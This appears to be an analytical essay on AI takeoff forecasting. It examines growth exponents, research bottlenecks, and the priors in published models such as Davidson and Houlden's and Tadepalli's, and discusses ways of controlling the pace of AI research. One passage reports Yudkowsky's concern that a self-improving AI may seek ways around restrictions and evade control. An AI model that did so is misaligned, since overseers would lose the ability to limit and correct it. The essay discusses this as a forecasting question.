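Controlled growth therefore required k to lie in a band about 0.006 wide, just above 1. In a nuclear explosion, k may be about 2.3. A flat distribution from 0 to 2.3 would give the band a probability of roughly 0.26%, but this would have been a very poor forecast, because Fermi's team was aiming for that band and had the means to hit it. Power reactors require even more precision, since operators and automatic controls must keep k at 1 on average to hold output constant.

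Yudkowsky says he does not intend the pile as an argument by analogy, and k does differ from q. Neutrons multiply exponentially at a fixed k above 1, whereas an AI's improvements may change how productive its next improvements are. Still, the pile is a clear counterexample to any general rule that narrow ranges are improbable. The narrow band made control difficult, but its width did not determine the probability that k would lie inside it.

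### Who could control the pace of AI research

Fermi had a theory that predicted k, instruments that tracked the reaction, and a rod that could change k almost at once. In AI research, the nearest equivalent of the rod is probably computing power. Companies decide how much of it to spend on research, how much work to give to AI, and how often people must approve changes. Ord mentions other possible restrictions, including limits on monthly gains in capability and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels.

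Most of these controls would slow or cap the pace, which changes the equation rather than q. With a cap of one doubling a month, for example, 20 doublings take at least 20 months even if q is 3.

Reducing computing power could also offset an exponent above 1. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, q is 1.39 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Developers could keep every later doubling at 4.5 months by cutting the computing power for AI research by about 18% each time A doubles. Twenty doublings would then take seven and a half years, and by the end developers would be using only about 2% of the original computing power for research.

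A single company could do this with its own hardware, but its rivals would overtake it if they continued at full speed. Controlling the whole takeoff would require an agreement among the leading developers or governments able to enforce a limit. It would also require measurements, and Chan and colleagues make visibility into the automation of AI research a policy priority.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list data that AI companies could share, such as how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also roughly estimate how close AI research is to accelerating without growth in outside inputs. In their model, progress accelerates if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They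 estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since companies launched coding agents, and that it has recently been increasing.

An up-to-date estimate of this kind could partly do what Fermi's instruments did. But this one relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and Ord warns that measurements of AI ability are too noisy to predict growth reliably near the threshold.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out, whereas an AI with the goal of improving itself further may look for ways around a restriction. He also thinks people understand the design of minds much less well than Fermi understood neutrons. These are good reasons to doubt that control would last, especially once AI is capable enough to evade it, but they are weaker early in a takeoff, when AI still depends on hardware that people own and can switch off.

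Successful control could make a gradual takeoff likely even if only a very narrow range of parameters would produce one. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that people will deliberately keep takeoff within that range must give a gradual takeoff a probability of at least 30%. A critic who argues for a lower figure has to show that people are unlikely to try or to succeed, and the narrowness of the range is relevant only because it makes success harder.

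### Bottlenecks that adjust

Progress can also run into limits that nobody chose. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is essential and a large amount of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another, and it is below 1 for tasks of this kind. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. At that value, if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a third of the economy, total output would rise by only 18%, because the other tasks, which they call weak links, would limit it.

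The same reasoning applies to research, although the limit can be much higher. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 and assumes human researchers can move to the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI could do 90% of the tasks and had unlimited computing power for them, research capacity could reach about 370 times that of the human researchers alone.

To see how a bottleneck affects the growth exponent, let s be the percentage by which useful research effort rises when AI labour rises by 1%. The exponent is then

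q = 1 + λ·s − β

While AI labour is the scarce input, s is close to 1. As AI labour becomes abundant and another input, such as computing power for experiments, becomes scarce, s falls towards 0. With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, q falls from 1.3 to 0.3, crossing the threshold.

If the supply of the other input is fixed, q stays near the threshold for a substantial part of the takeoff only if the inputs can replace each other fairly easily. Suppose research combines AI labour and experiments with a constant σ. While q falls from 1.1 to 0.9, A doubles about 0.6 times if σ is 0.3, 1.4 times if it is 0.5 and 13 times if it is 0.9. These doublings are also the fastest of the takeoff, because growth speeds up until q reaches 1 and then slows down.

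As AI automates more research tasks, q can also cross the threshold from below. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 9% against a threshold of 15%, which suggests that AI research may be approaching such a crossing. If other inputs are fixed, growth is slowest at the threshold, so q can stay near it longer. This makes values near 1 more likely for a while, but automation may then push q well past the threshold.

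A growing bottleneck has a different effect. Suppose computing power for experiments doubles every six months and is much scarcer than AI labour. Useful research effort then grows only as fast as computing power, and A grows r times as fast as computing power, as in Jones's population model. Twenty doublings of A take 10/r years, so any r from 1 to 20 gives a takeoff of between six months and ten years. The bottleneck changes the equation, so r = 1 is no longer the threshold between slowing and accelerating growth. However, as Growiec would expect, the model still needs a source of exponential growth, which here is computing power.

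Jones and Tonetti's economy adjusts in a related way. Automating more tasks increases the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, but as machines get better, the tasks they do become cheap and that share falls. In the baseline version, where the share of tasks that people do approaches zero but never reaches it, the two effects nearly cancel, and the owners' share settles at about 36%. The strength of the economy's feedback then depends on a number Φ, which has its own threshold at 1. If the population grows at a rate n and Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at

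g = Φ·n/(1 − Φ)

Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95 from the history of American business as a whole. With population growth of 1% a year, this gives long-run growth of 19% a year. The economy approaches that rate so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the current trend. If machines everywhere improved as quickly as they have in the computer industry, Φ would be 2.06 and growth would be singular, but income would not become infinite until around 2060.

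Φ = 0.95 is close to the threshold, but nothing in the model makes a value near the threshold likely. The 0.95 figure comes from historical data, and using data from the computer industry more than doubles it. Weak links mainly slow the economy at any given Φ, and an explosion around 2060 would be well outside the ten-year limit used for takeoffs here.

Other models allow a much faster explosion. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine feedback between fields of research with feedback from economic growth, which pays for more research. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

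This makes the speed of automation an important point of disagreement. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that people still have to decide which hypotheses to test, and that growth will not accelerate until machines can do the vast majority of such tasks. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote a more optimistic forecast that automated AI engineers would themselves solve the remaining bottlenecks.

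Some leaders of AI companies expect the human bottleneck in AI research to disappear soon. Lermen (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen cautions that such statements come from companies selling AI.

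Even if these predictions are right, other inputs could become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues discuss experiments, training data, and the computing power to train and run AI. They note that economic growth could pay for more of these inputs, and cite evidence that most algorithmic improvements also make better use of data. Trammell expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share their results directly. He expects this to bring a large one-off gain, after which further gains would need new research.

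AI might therefore remove a series of bottlenecks, and growth would speed up after each removal and slow down when it reached the next limit. That could keep the average exponent close to 1 over a long period, but only if new limits appeared about as fast as AI removed the old ones. None of these models gives a reason to expect such a balance.

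## The priors that takeoff models use

If nothing ties the returns parameter, r, to the threshold, forecasters have to estimate it. Several models from 2025 and 2026 do this, with a stated probability distribution for each input, so we can check how much of a forecast comes from data and how much from the shapes and ranges the modellers chose for those distributions.

### Estimates from human research

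Forecasters can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because people have been improving software for decades. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their roughest estimate covers algorithms of all kinds. On problems with a lot of data, the typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the American programming workforce grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4.

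Studies of single fields give lower figures. The table combines those in the Forethought report with others that Tadepalli lists. The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | – |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – |
| Computer vision | 1.3 to 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.4 |
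| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson think these figures miss two kinds of progress, each of which could double r: improvements to models after the main stage of training, and new software that makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. Including both brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power for experiments would stop growing in their scenario. On a logarithmic scale, that range is centred on the threshold. As calculated earlier, the chance of acceleration for this range is 33%, 50% or 67%, depending on whether the distribution is flat in 1/r, ln r or r.

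Chan and colleagues explain why such estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly while researchers were improving AI software, so some of the apparent software gains may have come from better hardware, which would make r lower. Most studies leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, and including them would make r higher. Researchers also often measure effort by counting the people who publish in a field. If they define the field too narrowly or too broadly, the count may grow faster or slower than the actual effort.

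### Davidson and Houlden's four distributions

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden assign a distribution to each of four parameters.

| Parameter | Range | Median | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up from full automation | 2 to 32 | 8 | log-uniform |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 to 16 | 11 | uniform |
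| Gain from parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | log-uniform |

The last parameter, the reduced exponent on labour from the first section, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles.

Their median for r comes from one measurement and five adjustments:

1. In computer vision, r was about 1.4.
2. More efficient training also lets developers build more capable models, so they double the figure to 2.8.
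3. Improvements after the main stage of training raise it to about 4.
4. Computing power for experiments stops growing, which lowers it to about 3.
5. Researchers used to get ever larger machines, each with its own easy discoveries. On fixed hardware this stops, which lowers r to about 1.7.
6. People will have made many of the easier improvements by 2030, which lowers it to about 1.2.

The range then extends by a factor of three in each direction. Davidson and Houlden base the second step on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5, and they settle on 2. If the range still extended by a factor of three each way, using 1.7 would give a final median of about 1.0 and a 51% chance that r exceeds 1, while using 2.5 would give a final median of about 1.5 and a 68% chance.

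To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers considered this scenario, and their answers implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast as before. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a factor of 28. A simple economic model gives a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8 because less capable AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements before full automation.

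The distance to the limits of software is the least certain input. The paper assumes that training the first AI able to automate all AI research takes about 10^28 calculations, compared with an estimated 10^24 for a human's lifetime of learning. It widens this gap of four factors of ten to a range of two to six. It then guesses a range for each of seven ways AI could learn more efficiently than people, such as studying better material or sharing what it learns directly between copies. The low guesses multiply to about 10^4 and the high ones to about 10^14, which the paper cuts to 10^10 because it seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding these 4 to 10 factors of ten to the first 2 to 6 gives a total of 6 to 16.

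Of the model runs on random draws from these distributions, 57% had at least three years of AI progress at recent rates within a single year, and 18% had at least ten. A large share of runs, 39%, therefore fell between three and ten years. Within four months, 41% of runs had at least three years of progress and 12% had at least ten.

Davidson and Houlden say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. The model holds computing power fixed, which probably makes its forecasts too slow. They think it understates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions, because it also leaves out radically new approaches to AI and the possibility that the current approach stops working.

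The AI Futures Project's 2025 takeoff forecast, which accompanied its scenario *AI 2027*, relied less on r. Its forecasters estimated how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without help from AI, and how much AI would speed up the work. They estimated a speed-up by a factor of 5 for an AI that matches the best human programmers, and 417 for one that matches the best AI researchers and is far faster and more numerous. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that forecast's median scenario.

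### Changing the shape and the range

Davidson and Houlden explain where they centre the distribution for r, but they don't defend its log-uniform shape. On the same range, from 0.4 to 3.6, the chance that r exceeds 1 is:

- 58% if the distribution is flat in ln r, as they assume: ln 3.6/ln 9
- 81% if it is flat in r: 2.6/3.2
- 33% if it is flat in 1/r: 0.72/2.22

However, these three distributions don't fit the evidence equally well. The flat distribution over r has a median of 2.0, and the one over 1/r has a median of 0.72, while the adjustments above lead to 1.2. Any distribution with a median of 1.2 gives r at least a 50% chance of exceeding 1. The shape of the distribution determines only how much probability lies between 1 and 1.2 and is added to that 50%, which is 8% for the log-uniform distribution. Forecasters therefore have a reason to reject the figure of 33% if they trust the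 median, but not if they know only the range.

The choice of range changes the probability that r falls in a fixed window around the threshold more than it changes the probability of acceleration. The next table shows the probability that r lies between 0.8 and 1.25 for ranges with a midpoint of 1.2 on a logarithmic scale.

| Range of r | Flat in ln r | Flat in r | Flat in 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
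| 0.6 to 2.4 | 32% | 25% | 36% |
| 0.4 to 3.6 | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| 0.12 to 12 | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| 0.012 to 120 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

With the log-uniform shape, widening the range from the second row to the last reduces the window's probability from one in five to one in twenty, while the chance that r exceeds 1 falls only from 58% to 52%. A forecaster who doubts the evidence and widens a flat distribution in response therefore assigns less probability to values near the threshold, despite having learned nothing new about AI.

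Converting r into the growth exponent, q, has the opposite effect. In this model

q = 1 + p·(1 − 1/r)

With p at its median of 0.3, the full range of r from 0.4 to 3.6 corresponds to q from 0.55 to 1.22. Most of that range of q lies within the takeoff window for 20 doublings that start at one a month, which runs from 0.78 to 1.25. If r stays fixed during the takeoff and both r and p follow the published distributions, q has about a 76% chance of falling in the window, compared with 23% under a uniform distribution over q from 0 to 2.

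This probability depends on how fast the takeoff starts. The median speed-up of 8 shortens the first doubling to 11 days, which moves the window to between 0.68 and 1.04 and lowers its probability to 39%. That is still more than twice this window's 18% probability under the even spread.

Values of q near 1 are likely here mainly because p is small. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of software progress to computing power for experiments, and they assume that parallel researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Both assumptions weaken the feedback from additional AI labour. They also weaken the effect of harder problems, because β equals p/r, so a smaller p means a smaller β for a given r.

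Davidson and Houlden draw p and r independently, but they raise the objection that p and β are the more basic quantities. They reply that the best evidence is about r, so someone who raises their estimate of p should usually raise their estimate of β too. This choice barely affects the odds of acceleration. Their ranges imply values of β from about 0.04 to 1.5, and drawing β log-uniformly from that range, independently of p, would lower the chance that r exceeds 1 from 58% to 55%.

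### Returns that fall during the takeoff

So far r has stayed fixed, but in Davidson and Houlden's simulations it falls steadily to zero at the ceiling. If r starts at r₀ and the ceiling is N doublings away, then after i doublings

r = r₀·(1 − i/N)

This equals 1 when i = N(1 − 1/r₀), so every run that starts above the threshold later falls below it. r reaches the threshold after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling if it starts at 1.2, after half of them if it starts at 2, and after 72% if it starts at 3.6.

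Any probability density over the starting value of r gives r = 1 a probability of zero, yet r passes through 1 in 58% of the runs. Chan and colleagues and Forethought also expect returns to fall below the threshold eventually, because software can't improve forever on the same hardware. Once returns fall, whether takeoff is gradual also depends on how long growth stays near the threshold and how fast it is by then.

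To calculate this, we need N. The simulation measures software by the research labour it supplies, which doubles faster than training efficiency, so N is larger than the 20 to 53 doublings of training efficiency in the 6 to 16 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of AI progress to software, so a year of overall progress equals two years of software progress alone. Software has recently doubled every three months, which gives eight doublings per year of overall progress, or 48 to 128 over 6 to 16 years. The table uses the midpoint, 88 doublings, with p at 0.3 and a first doubling of 11 days.

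| Starting r | Doublings before r falls to 1 | Fastest pace, compared with the start | Time with r between 1.25 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 15 | 1.3 times | 9 months |
| 2 | 44 | 17 times | 2 weeks |
| 3.6 | 64 | 900 times | 4 hours |

The first row uses the median value of every parameter. Progress speeds up by a third and then slows again, so growth is close to exponential for about nine months. In that time software doubles 29 times, equivalent to more than three and a half years of overall progress at recent rates. Growth near the threshold can therefore last through much of a takeoff even if r is not precisely adjusted, but it can still be much faster than today's progress.

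By contrast, if r starts at 2, progress accelerates for about four months before r falls to 1.25. Software then doubles about 20 times in two weeks while r is near 1. In the last row, a doubling takes 19 minutes at the peak, far less than any likely minimum generation time, so the model probably stops being valid before then.

The fastest pace, as a multiple of the starting pace, is roughly

2^(p·N·(1 − (1 + ln r₀)/r₀))

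It rises steeply with r₀, so the upper part of the prior matters. Davidson and Houlden describe 2.5 as close to the median among starting values above 1, but the median under their log-uniform distribution is 1.9, the square root of 3.6. At 1.9, software has to double seven times before the pace of progress doubles once, compared with between five and six times at 2.5.

How r falls is also a guess. Davidson and Houlden say that returns could drop much earlier if large improvements need huge experiments, or could stay close to their starting value until software is within a factor of ten of its limits. If r started at 2 and stayed there for the first 80 of the 88 doublings, the pace would reach about 4,000 times its starting value instead of peaking at 17 times. The way r falls can therefore matter as much as the distribution over its starting value.

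A takeoff that starts below the threshold can still be fast. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson add that people could keep growth close to exponential by repeatedly restricting AI research when progress seems too fast and lifting the restrictions when it seems too slow, much as many governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

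### Tadepalli's two conditions

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs sufficient returns on both AI's efficiency and its capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

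He estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. For efficiency he combines four studies. Half of the weight goes to a study of how quickly the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen, after removing the effect of better hardware. It finds a rate of 1.17 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about a threefold improvement. Three studies of training efficiency share the other half and find rates of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The weighted average is 0.92. Staff at leading AI companies have grown at about 0.86 a year, so

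efficiency returns = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07

This value is barely above the threshold, and it depends on the weights given to the studies. The first study alone would give returns of 1.36, while the study with the lowest rate, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, would give 0.10.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 per year. He attributes 46% of this growth to software. How much more work a longer horizon automates depends on how research work is divided between short and long tasks. He assumes that above four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than a given length falls as a power of that length, with an exponent of 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that still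 needs people.

The last ingredient is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. Tadepalli takes his value of 0.61 from an earlier model of AI and the economy, because no direct estimate exists. The result is

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. The number looks comfortably above 1, but the exponent of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers it to 0.52.

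Tadepalli therefore gives every input a distribution and makes 200,000 draws.

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The median draw for capability is much lower than the baseline because the distributions for two parameters are centered below their baseline values. σ is uniform between 0 and 0.83, so its median is 0.415, compared with a baseline of 0.61. The exponent for task length is log-uniform between 0.52 and 1.87, so its median is 0.99, compared with a baseline of 1.31.

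The choice of variable matters here too. Capability returns are proportional to 1/(1 − σ). The median of that factor is 1.7 under his even spread over σ, but an even spread over the factor itself, between the same limits, would double the median to 3.4.

But this choice has little effect on the main result. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80%. Even if capability returns were always high enough, the share of explosions could rise only to 56%. Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

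Tadepalli's distributions also imply a chance of nearly 40% that efficiency returns lie between 0.8 and 1.25, about twice the chance that Davidson and Houlden's distribution gives for r in the same interval. The difference comes from the shapes of the distributions as well as the evidence behind them. Tadepalli uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale for efficiency progress, which makes central values more likely than extreme ones, while Davidson and Houlden's log-uniform distribution weights them equally on that scale.

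The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion when the distributions are chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli, who chose them, warns that it "is not the probability" of one. The growth rates behind those distributions come from different periods. His model also omits the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion, and the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, which could cause one. Returns never fall in this model, so an explosion never ends once it starts, unlike in Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

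### Objections to the ranges and the formality

After Davidson and Houlden published their model, a critic questioned how they had chosen the limits on software improvement. For example, they guess that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could make learning 3 to 30 times as efficient. The critic asked why the upper bound wasn't 300 or three million, since known physical limits hardly restrict it.

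Davidson agreed that this guess was especially poorly grounded. He had asked people with relevant expertise how large such gains might be and then had others review the answers. He also accepted that the true uncertainty was probably wider than the published range, which would raise the chance of a very dramatic explosion. But he denied that this was a flaw in the model, arguing that the limits of software are that uncertain.

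He also argued that the evidence should reduce confidence in extreme forecasts. Ten years of progress would require efficiency to improve by about ten orders of magnitude, more than many technologies have achieved in their whole history. Even if r starts above 1, he thinks there is a good chance it would fall below 1 along the way.

Part of the apparent width comes from adding all the low guesses together and all the high ones together. If the seven possible gains over human learning were independent and each log-uniform over its range, their product would almost certainly lie between 6 and 12 orders of magnitude. The published range for this part is 4 to 10. The critic's objection therefore applies mostly to the individual guesses and to the decision to cut the top of the range from 14 to 10.

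The critic complained more broadly that the work looked more rigorous than its evidence justified. Readers who saw the equations and simulation might not notice that important inputs came from five people's guesses. Another critic said that a calculation is only as accurate as its least accurate input, so an informal guess might be better.

Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that most of the paper's length comes from estimating the inputs in several ways. Writing the model down lets other people see the assumptions and replace them. But he sympathised with the worry about false precision, added warnings about guesswork, and stopped describing the paper as an estimate of "exactly" how big the explosion would be.

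A simulation can't add evidence to the ranges it starts from, so the 57% figure mostly reflects those ranges. But when a forecaster states a distribution, anyone who disagrees with it can substitute their own and calculate how much the result changes. They can't do that if the forecaster only calls a range narrow.

Some results also depend on the disputed ranges much more than others do. With limits spread evenly between 6 and 16 years of progress, 40% of the runs reach their limit before ten years of progress, so they can't fit ten years of progress into one year. Raising the upper end to 26 years would halve that share.

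Davidson and Houlden tried something similar in a version where AI takes over research gradually. That version starts earlier, so they moved the limits to between 9 and 19 years away and raised the range of r to between 0.57 and 5.1. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, while the chance of at least three years rose only from 56% to 59%.
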